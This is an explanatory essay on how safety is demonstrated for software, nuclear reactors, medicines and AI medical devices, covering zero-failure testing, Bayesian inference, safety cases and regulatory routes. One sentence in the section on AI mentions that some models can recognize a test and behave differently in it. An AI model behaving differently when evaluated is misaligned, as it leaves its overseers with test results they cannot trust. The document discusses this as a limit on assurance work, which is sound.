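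Experts therefore had to weigh the evidence informally. They agreed that it supported 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. Claiming less for one part of a plant after weighing the evidence is legitimate if the other parts can make up the difference. But it is troubling that the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from expert judgement, which no test had yet confirmed.

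Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) write in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the final version later faced a statistical test of 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,600 needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand with 99% confidence. Littlewood seems to put the number at 46,000, which would have supported the original target. The two accounts conflict, and the smaller figure fits the final claim better.

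*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) is the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear authorities. Its general lesson is that safety cases should not require more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate. British practice at the time set the limit at 1 in 10,000. The group also called the recent British experience very expensive, given the modest figure the regulator finally accepted.

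The industry has since tried to reach that limit by testing. In 2017, EDF proposed running 50,000 tests on the final software for the protection system at Hinkley Point C, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. Passing them all would show, with 99% confidence, that the software's probability of failure on demand is slightly below 1 in 10,000. ONR now recommends such tests in its guidance, including for "smart" instruments, which contain small programs.

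### Where AI strains the assumptions

The formula is simple, but it depends on four conditions that are difficult to meet. The tester must draw the trials from the operational profile, which is the set of situations the system encounters in real use and their frequencies. The trials must be independent, the system must stay the same, and somebody must notice every failure. A reactor's protection system comes close to meeting all four conditions.

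May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) explain in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that a simulator must produce inputs that the plant could have produced, and in realistic proportions. Engineers can do this for a reactor because the list of events, such as lost coolant, failed pumps and stuck control rods, is fairly short, and they can estimate how often each one happens. A program that reads brain scans receives far more varied inputs. Suppose that 1 patient in 500 has a metal clip that makes the program miss strokes, and that the test hospital left such patients out. The program could pass 3,000 trials and still fail once in 500 uses. Using the program may also change the mix of patients, if doctors begin to order scans for milder symptoms. A general-purpose model has no settled mix of inputs, since users can ask it anything. Some models can also recognize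 a test and behave differently in it.

The results also apply only to the version tested. Retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour on any input, so its maker can't retest only the part that changed. Suppose a company wants to support a claim that its scan reader fails no more than once in 10,000 scans, using new cases from a hospital that does 100 scans a day. Collecting the 30,000 cases it needs would take 300 days. If the company updates the program every month, it will never finish testing a version before replacing it.

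Failures are easy to recognize in reactor tests, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. For a brain scan, the right answer may depend on a panel of radiologists, who may disagree or miss the same faint signs as the software. If the checkers notice only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

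The easiest condition to overlook is that tests must be independent. A protection system usually resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. But 3,000 scans from 300 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may fail because of something that happened several tests earlier.

A company with enough money can solve most of these problems for a narrow medical program by collecting scans from many hospitals and following up the patients. For a general-purpose model, I expect the main obstacle to be the missing operational profile, because without one it isn't clear what a failure rate refers to.

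### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything that engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, then uses the test results to update those probabilities. But few people can honestly describe their beliefs about every possible rate, and choosing a probability curve for convenience can introduce unjustified optimism.

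Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one limited statement from the assessor. It fills in everything else with the assumptions that give the least confidence in the system.

Suppose that the target is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. After studying the code and its development, an assessor is 80% sure that the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or better, and has no view about the other 20%. In the worst case, a good system fails exactly once in 100,000 demands, and a bad one only just misses the target, because that makes the two hardest to tell apart by testing. After n clean demands, the probability that the system meets the target is

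0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 17,300 failure-free demands, compared with 30,000 under the simple formula. The result is also more useful because it gives the probability that the system is good enough, not just the probability that a bad system would have passed.

How much testing this saves depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no tests, one who starts 90% sure needs about 8,300 demands, and one who starts 50% sure needs about 32,700, which is more than the simple formula requires. Using ordinary Bayesian methods, Littlewood and Strigini also found that when the target is far beyond what anyone can test, people finish with a strong belief only if they started with one.

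One possible justification for being 80% sure is the record of earlier projects. If a team's method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three give 80%. But showing by testing that each of those three systems had reached a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 demands would have taken about 300,000 demands without a failure per system.

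Machine learning makes it harder to show that failures are rare. Analysts can read ordinary code for mistakes, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and its good record may not carry over when it is retrained on different data. Conservative Bayesian inference is still worth using for such systems, mainly because it requires assessors to state their starting belief, which a regulator can then challenge.

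### What a proof can cover

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematical proof. A test checks one input at a time, while a proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody thought to try.

To verify a neural network, an engineer first writes down a property it should have, such as "if no pixel in this scan changes by more than 1%, the diagnosis stays the same". Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs and output the total or zero, whichever is larger. Once we specify which units output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a computer can check exactly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, so verification programs calculate limits on what each unit can output and use them to rule out most combinations at once. Engineers have proved such properties for the small networks in an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system,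 for example that one of them advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

That property was easy to state because distance, speed and angle describe the situation completely. Nobody can write a formula for "a scan that shows a stroke". Engineers instead prove that small changes to particular scans don't change the network's diagnosis, but this doesn't cover scans that differ more from those examples. If the original diagnosis was wrong, the proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong diagnosis for similar scans. A new scanner or a patient who moves may also change the image in ways that can't be described by limiting how much each pixel changes.

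In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection to proofs about ordinary software. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. Proofs can also contain errors, and a faulty proof doesn't indicate how often the system will fail. Better tools have reduced errors in proofs, but they can't fix a description that leaves something out.

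Proof may be more useful for a simple backup to the AI. Littlewood showed how this could help at a plant like Sizewell B. Suppose a complex primary system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure its simple backup is perfect. If we conservatively assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does, the probability that both fail together is at most 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in a million, which no feasible test could have shown directly. The calculation assumes that the primary system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup contains a fault. That is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, though a mistake in a shared specification could still undermine it.

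An AI controller could replace the primary system even if the reliability claimed for it were far lower. If it failed once in 1,000 demands, the same backup would bring the combined failure rate to 1 in 100,000. But this works only where a simple device can recognize danger and take a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor or stopping a drug pump at a maximum dose. It would not work for software that looks for strokes on scans, because no simple device can detect a missed stroke.

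## How a reactor is shown to be safe

Nobody can test a plant by running full-scale accidents, so most of the evidence that it is safe comes from calculation. The developer works out what could go wrong, calculates how the plant would respond, and checks the calculations against experiments on smaller equipment.

### The accidents a plant must survive

The developer starts by listing initiating events, meaning events that could disturb normal operation. A pump may stop, a pipe may break, the plant may lose its connection to the grid, or an earthquake may cause all of these at once. Engineers study the records of other plants and go through the design part by part, asking what would happen if each part failed. They will analyse only the events on the list, so an omission can undermine the rest of the analysis.

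They then group similar events and choose the most demanding in each group as a design basis accident, which the plant must withstand without exceeding set limits on radiation release. The biggest accident isn't always the most demanding. Before 1979, American analysts concentrated on the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe. At Three Mile Island that year, a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

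The analysis is deliberately pessimistic. Part 53, the newest set of American licensing rules, requires applicants to assume that the accident happens, however unlikely it is, and to follow it until the plant reaches a safe and stable state. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* lets them count only on equipment they have classified as safety-related and on certain operator actions. The analysis has to leave out a pump without that classification, even if the pump would probably save the plant in practice.

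### Why engineers run the code 59 times

The best-known design basis accident is the loss of coolant. In most reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If a main pipe breaks, much of that water turns to steam and escapes within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, initially at about 6% of full power. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, enough to boil away about 70 kilograms of cold water every second. Emergency pumps have to refill the core before the fuel gets too hot.

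The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the tubes brittle. When the emergency water arrives, brittle tubes may shatter and spill fuel into the channels the water must flow through. American rules for water-cooled reactors therefore limit the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C).

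A computer code calculates that temperature by dividing the plant into many small volumes. For each one, it works out how much water, steam and heat flow in and out during a fraction of a second, and it repeats this until the core is under water again. Some of the equations are basic physics, but others are curves fitted to experiments, such as the one for the rate at which a hot tube loses heat to a mixture of steam and droplets. These curves can be badly wrong outside the conditions of the experiments. Part 53 requires applicants to qualify their codes for the whole range of conditions in which they use them.

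Engineers check their safety calculations against measurements from experiments. Between 1978 and 1985, a team in Idaho repeatedly let the coolant out of a small working reactor called LOFT and recorded how hot the fuel became. LOFT had about one-sixtieth the power of a large plant, so analysts must also show that its results apply at full size.

Even a good code needs inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how much heat the fuel still gives off and how well the fuel conducts it. The older method was to choose a pessimistic value for each input, for example by adding 20% to that heat. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted realistic calculations if the applicant shows a high probability, in practice 95%, of staying below the limit. Engineers give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, run the code with a value picked at random from each range, and then repeat the process with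 new random values.

They need enough runs to find out how hot the cladding could plausibly get. Call T the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. One run has a 95% chance of staying below T, and 59 independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5%. The chance that at least one run reaches T is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If at least one run reaches T, the hottest run does. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are no hotter than the hottest of the 59 results. Fifty-eight runs would give only 94.9% confidence. If the hottest run peaks at 1,050°C, the plant meets the limit by a margin of 154°C.

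This is the zero-failure formula again, with "hotter than T" in place of "failed". The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which helps greatly when each run takes hours. But the formula covers only the uncertainty that engineers put into the inputs. If the code underestimates the temperature by 200 degrees, it will do so in all 59 runs.

The hottest result also depends partly on chance, so another 59 runs would give a different one. A company that ran ten batches and submitted the coolest would have about a 39% chance of reporting a temperature below T, instead of the intended 5%. Analysts therefore have to choose the procedure before they see any results. They can also get steadier results by doing more runs, since after 93 they may use the second-hottest result with the same confidence.

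The remaining 5% applies only if the pipe breaks, which should happen far less often than once in 1,000 years at any one reactor. Even then, cladding that exceeds the limit may survive, so the 5% is not the chance of a meltdown.

### Layers of defence and the risk that remains

Designers put several barriers between the fuel and the public, so proof of safety doesn't have to depend on a single calculation. The cladding holds in the radioactive material, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the fuel, and a containment building surrounds them. Separate systems control the reactor, shut it down and cool it. This is called defence in depth, and it works only if the layers don't fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut off the power from the grid and the tsunami then disabled all but one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators.

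Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often the layers would fail together. If a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the break would lead to core damage once in 10 million years. If the containment fails in a tenth of those cases, a large release would follow once in 100 million years. Analysts repeat this calculation for thousands of accident sequences and add up the results, making separate estimates for faults that could disable several systems at once.

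PRA can show that engineers are worrying about the wrong accidents. The first full assessment, which the NRC published in 1975, found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that the rules focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later supported this finding, since it involved both a small leak and human errors.

A PRA's totals deserve less trust. The NRC uses one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, which is about one every 4,000 years of operation. Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate, and they happened at old plants of different designs. Still, a PRA can't include an accident sequence that nobody thought of, so its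 total is more likely to be too low than too high. Part 53 accepts a PRA or another systematic evaluation of risk, and requires the operator to update it at least every five years.

The developer then submits the analysis, often thousands of pages, and the regulator's specialists ask questions about it and sometimes repeat the calculations with their own codes. Because the regulator approves the design before the plant is built, inspectors check during construction that the builders follow it. If the analysis assumes a valve closes in five seconds and the real one takes twelve, its conclusions may no longer hold. Before loading fuel, the operator runs the cooling system at its working temperature and pressure. Afterward, the operator raises the power in steps and compares the measurements with the predictions.

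### British safety cases and American rules

In Britain, all of this goes into the safety case, which engineers often organize as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the emergency system can cool the fuel after the largest pipe break. The evidence would include pump tests and the 59 code runs, and the argument would be the reasons that evidence is enough to support the claim.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to challenge. A reader might notice that the pump tests used clean water, whereas a real break could fill the water with debris. A list of successful pump tests would not show this problem. At the Swedish plant Barsebäck in 1992, steam from an open valve tore insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris clogged the strainers in front of the emergency pumps.

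British regulation is goal-setting, meaning the law states the aim and the dutyholder proposes and defends a way to meet it. American regulation has traditionally been prescriptive, as with the 1,204°C cladding limit. Developers who bring water-cooled reactors to Britain generally keep that limit, but they have to justify it. A prescriptive rule is quicker to check and harder to dispute, but it is written for a certain type of plant. The cladding limit does not fit some new reactors, which dissolve their fuel in molten salt and have no cladding.

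Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the agency finished these rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before its deadline, and they took effect on 29 April. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants can still use the older rules in Parts 50 and 52 instead. Part 53 sets safety criteria for the plant as a whole and leaves applicants to define what each safety feature must achieve, so a molten-salt developer can propose a limit suited to molten salt.

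This brings American practice closer to British practice, but differences remain. Part 53 still prescribes much of the analysis, including how applicants must treat design basis accidents. British operators also have to keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even after they have met every numerical target. The final version of Part 53 left out a requirement related to ALARA, the American counterpart of ALARP in radiation protection. The NRC told critics that a reference to its existing radiation standards was sufficient, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*.

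Flexible rules also require work that prescriptive rules don't, because someone has to judge whether an applicant's own measure of risk is sound. Months after Part 53 took effect, the NRC was still collecting comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to developing such measures.

The NRC has since proposed loosening the older rules too. Under its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, applicants could replace prescriptive criteria with their own, and would no longer have to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod if they proposed another suitable accident. The agency expects the package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. The riskiest proposal may be to let operators change some of the methods behind their safety calculations without the NRC's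 prior review, provided they have an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and measuring the uncertainty. The 59 runs can't reveal a flaw in the code, and this change would remove one of the few outside checks that might.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had completed for the Ministry of Defence the year before, rated that kind of fire as improbable.

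In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, yet the ministry and its independent adviser accepted it. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. The people who wrote the case already believed the aircraft was safe and wrote it to document that belief. He also complained that safety cases in general had become too long and obscure for the people who operated the equipment, and that people wrote them mainly to satisfy a requirement.

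Nancy Leveson, who had tested whether separately written programs fail independently, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, as people usually do with a conclusion they favour. She wanted them to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had measured whether safety cases prevent accidents.

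Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. Other defenders have tried to build Leveson's objection into the method. They ask authors to record the strongest reasons for doubting each claim, and to treat the claim as unsupported until somebody has answered them. This improves the method if an outsider raises the doubts, but authors who write their own objections can choose easy ones.

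Nuclear operators also have a regulator outside the company, whereas the Ministry of Defence oversaw its own aircraft. That makes a repeat of the Nimrod case less likely, though ONR's inspectors examine only a sample of each safety case. Prescriptive rules don't solve the problem either, since an applicant can adjust a calculation until it passes. The criticism seems right about the risk of self-deception, but that is a better reason to have hostile readers examine the written argument than to drop it.

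### Putting AI inside the plant

A conventional safety case traces each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, which is very hard to do for a trained model. Suppose an operator wants cameras that spot leaks in a pump room. A leak on video is as hard to define as a stroke on a scan, and if somebody could define it, ordinary software would probably be enough. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the training data has to serve as the specification. Engineers also can't find the part of the model that detects leaks.

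In research report RRR-133, which ONR published in April 2026, the British safety consultancy Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The developer should therefore focus most of the safety case on the plant around the AI.

Sometimes the developer can show that no output of the AI would be dangerous. For example, an AI might adjust a flow rate while a conventional device keeps it between 95% and 105% of normal. If every flow in that range is safe, including rapid swings across it, the plant can tolerate whatever the AI does. But as Adelard notes, the plant could then tolerate a random number generator too. The developer still has to show that the AI does the job better than a simpler controller, or there is no reason to accept the added complexity.

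If some of the AI's outputs could be dangerous, other equipment has to catch them. Monitoring the outputs is the most promising approach, because conventional software can check whether a temperature or valve position stays within safe bounds. Tight bounds are easier to justify but remove much of the benefit of using AI. Monitoring the inputs is harder. A simple program can check that a pressure reading is within range, but it can't easily detect when a camera image is too unlike the training images for the model to handle. Many models also output a confidence score with each answer. Adelard warns that these scores are not probabilities and should not be used in reliability calculations.

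Where neither approach works, the developer can argue that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box might occasionally damage the box, but it spares workers a regular dose of radiation. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives this example. In their joint principles, the regulators favour the simplest technology that will do the job and several independent layers of defence around any AI. The principles are not binding, and none of the three regulators has to accept a system because another did.

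The regulators also describe a subtler danger from AI that has no safety role. Such an AI might recommend less maintenance on a plant's turbine, causing the turbine to stop unexpectedly more often. Each stop can force the reactor to shut down, so the protection system would have to work more often than its designers assumed.

As a rough example, suppose that an AI controller's mistakes are allowed to cause at most one accident in a million years, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The controller may then trigger the protection system at most once in 100 years. Showing this by observation would take 300 years of operation without a demand. If the plant has a second, independent protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands, the controller may trigger the two systems up to ten times a year, and about four months without a demand would be enough. Conventional protection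 can therefore lower the reliability required of the AI to a level that people can test, although the AI's reliability still matters.

Human supervisors are a weaker layer of protection than they seem. They help only if they can tell that the AI is wrong in time to act. The three regulators observe that reactor operators can memorize the logic of conventional circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but can't do this with a neural network. Operators may also stop checking an AI that is usually right, as doctors may with an AI note-taker. Adelard says organisations sometimes keep a person in the loop mainly so that somebody can take the blame.

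Testing could quantify the failure probability of some AI components, although CNSC, ONR and NRC also state that no method exists to do this. The zero-failure formula doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so an AI that reads a fixed set of plant instruments could be tested on the same 50,000 simulated demands as the protection software at Hinkley Point C. The regulators' statement is much closer to the truth for the leak-spotting camera, which has no known operational profile.

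### Arguing for the AI component itself

The developer still has to cover the machine-learning model in the safety case. In 2021 the University of York published a method for this, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, and at each one the engineers write the matching part of the safety case.

For the leak-spotting camera, they would first establish what the system does in the plant and which hazards it affects. They would turn this into a measurable requirement, such as flagging 99% of leaks above a certain size within ten seconds, even when steam hides part of the pipe. Next they would define and collect the data, train the model, and test it on data withheld from the people who trained it. Finally, they would check it again after connecting it to the real cameras and alarms.

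The data stage is easy to get wrong. Leaks are rare, so engineers may include more of them in the training data, which Adelard considers reasonable. But they can't use the same mix to predict how the system will perform in the plant. Suppose the model flags 99% of video clips that show a leak and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test where half the clips show leaks, 99% of its alarms are correct, but in a plant where one clip in 10,000 shows a leak, only about 1% are. Operators who receive about 100 false alarms for each real one will probably start ignoring them.

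AMLAS makes such gaps easier to find, but it can't determine whether 99% is good enough, because that depends on the plant. If moisture sensors would catch the same leaks a few minutes later, 90% may be enough, while a camera with no backup might need a figure too high for anyone to demonstrate. AMLAS was also written for models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it fits an image classifier much better than a general-purpose assistant in the control room.

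The regulators' joint principles sort AI systems by how independently they act and how serious a failure would be. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the companion document in RRR-133, adds a third factor, whether anyone would notice the failure, and rates the risk as follows.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
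| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

This is a useful addition, because a plausible wrong answer can do damage for months, while the plant may lose only a day's output from an obvious failure. The ratings are judgements, and they leave out how often failures happen, which Adelard considers too hard to estimate for many models. The "low" rating for a system that doesn't affect safety functions also depends on proving that it doesn't, and the turbine example shows how easily engineers could miss an indirect effect.

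Adelard recommends starting with systems that predict maintenance needs or group alarms for operators. An AI that can shut down the reactor could follow, with a conventional system or an operator as backup, but Adelard advises leaving fully autonomous systems until later. ONR has already explored computer vision with the industry in a sandbox (ONR, 2026). Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components for undemanding roles within one to five years, and thinks developers may be able to justify AI in control rooms in three to ten, depending on how much the industry wants it and how fast research progresses.

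## How medicines and medical devices are shown to be safe

Reactor developers rely mostly on calculation, but a drug company can give a new medicine to a few thousand volunteers before selling it. The medicine may harm those volunteers, so the company has to start with a few people and justify each larger test.

### From animals to the third phase

Toxicologists first test a drug on cells and animals. They give rising doses to at least two species, usually a rodent and a non-rodent, to find the highest dose that does no harm. The first human volunteers normally get a tenth of the equivalent dose or less. These tests catch ordinary poisons, such as the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, but they can miss harm that depends on human biology. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six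 were soon in intensive care with failing organs.

Human trials come in three phases.

| Phase | Typical participants | Main purpose | Side effect it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Find a dose that people can tolerate | 1 in 10, if 30 people take the drug |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Choose a dose and look for signs that the drug works | 1 in 100, if 300 take it |
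| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Compare benefits and harms with those of a placebo or another treatment | 1 in 500, if 1,500 take it |

The last column uses the same 3/p rule as reliability testing to show how many people must take the drug for there to be a 95% chance that at least one of them will suffer the side effect. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 people taking it in a phase 3 trial will be affected. Doctors will probably discover the problem only after the drug goes on sale.

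Common illnesses are harder to attribute to a drug because some patients would have had them anyway. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a heart attack during a trial from 2% to 3%. With 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would require about 3,800 people in each group.

The comparison group shows what would have happened without the drug. Most people with back pain feel better within weeks whatever they take, so a trial that gave everybody the drug would make almost any pill look effective. The groups also have to be alike. If doctors choose who gets a new drug, they may give it to their stronger patients, who would have done better anyway. Randomisation prevents this by assigning patients by chance, which tends to even out all differences between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure.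 Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't influence the results.

In the 1980s, many American doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in a randomised trial, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. Doctors had relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and a surrogate can improve while patients get worse. Regulators still accept some surrogates, such as blood pressure, because waiting for deaths can take years.

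### Three routes for devices in the United States

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the older device |
| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing suitable to compare them with | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the rules that the FDA sets for the new device type |
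| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials |

To get 510(k) clearance from the FDA, a maker compares its new device with an older one, called the "predicate". Both must have the same intended use. If the new device works differently, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so small losses in performance can add up. If each of five successive scan-reading devices missed 2% more strokes than the one before, the last would miss about 10% more than the original. The FDA cleared DePuy's all-metal ASR XL hip implant through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because it was failing in unusually many patients.

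UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is a recent example. A doctor sets the starting and maximum insulin doses and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. UpDoc's predicate was an earlier insulin program called d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted usability studies with patients and clinicians, documents on how it had designed and tested the software, and a plan for later changes. The FDA (2025) cleared the app 12 weeks after receiving the application.

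In UpDoc's app, a fixed algorithm sets the dose and a language model only handles the conversation, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This makes the clearance less risky, because engineers can check the algorithm's arithmetic without a clinical trial. But the conversation can go wrong too, and the FDA's summary doesn't mention a language model. UpDoc advertises the app as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", but the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The department may be leaving out devices in which the language model doesn't make the medical decision. The FDA does let a few companies offer generative AI products before authorisation, under a pilot called TEMPO.

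Some makers do run clinical studies for 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared SmartAdjust, software that controls an insulin pump, through this route after a study in people with type 2 diabetes. Their blood sugar control was better than before the study. But the study had no separate comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the extra attention patients get in a study.

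The De Novo route requires more evidence because there is no predicate to compare the new device with. In 2018 the FDA used it for IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The maker had tested it on about 900 patients at ten clinics, where it detected the disease in about 87% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others. Makers of later eye-screening programs could then name IDx-DR as their predicate.

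Few AI devices have taken the two more demanding routes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices that the FDA had listed by 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

### How notified bodies assess a device

EU law has no direct equivalent of 510(k). The maker has to show that its device meets a general list of safety and performance requirements and write a clinical evaluation that weighs all the relevant evidence. It may use clinical data from another company's device only if the two are very similar, down to the software algorithms, and it has sufficient access to the other device's data. Rivals rarely grant that access, so using another device's evidence is harder than in the United States.

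The notified body reads the technical documents, audits the manufacturer's quality system and issues a certificate, but it seldom tests the device itself. This weakness became widely known in 2010, when French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had a valid certificate, and the notified body had not uncovered the fraud during its announced visits. The EU's 2017 device regulation therefore tightened supervision of notified bodies and required unannounced audits.

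The same regulation moved most diagnostic software out of the lowest risk class. A program that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment now normally needs a notified body's certificate, and it is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. This requirement is stricter on paper than the FDA's 510(k) process, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the EU publishes much less about the evidence behind each device.

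### The evidence behind AI devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried to count the trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked the registry entries by hand, and searched a database of medical papers for published results. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which are planned before the data are collected. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

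Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of them, and nearly three-quarters had fewer than 500 participants. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The real number of trials is higher, because the method misses any trial that the FDA's summary pages don't link to. The review's reference list includes MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening that enrolled more than 100,000 Swedish women. But its table of linked trials lists none run in a single country outside the United States, so MASAI is missing. The table also classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. The review didn't count trials for devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices.

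Other counts suggest the general picture is right. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that the FDA's summaries described a study for just over half of the 691 devices it examined, and a randomised trial for six. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of the devices it examined had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had been tried on existing patient data and 22.8% reported no clinical testing. Makers have mostly shown that their software can read stored images, and much less often that doctors and patients do better with it.

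Many of these devices arguably don't need an outcome trial. A program that measures the curve of a spine on an X-ray does what a person would do with a ruler, so it can be judged on its accuracy. Accuracy can also be enough when earlier trials have shown that acting on the right diagnosis helps. For example, randomised trials have found that quickly removing certain blood clots from the brain reduces disability. For a program that flags those clots, it may be enough to show that it finds them and that doctors then act sooner.

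Outcome trials may also be too small to detect a modest benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues want every AI device to be tested after clearance in an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients. If 10% of patients would normally die, a trial of 2,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the software cuts deaths to about 6.5%. Hardly any diagnostic program could reduce deaths that much, so useful tools would often appear to have failed.

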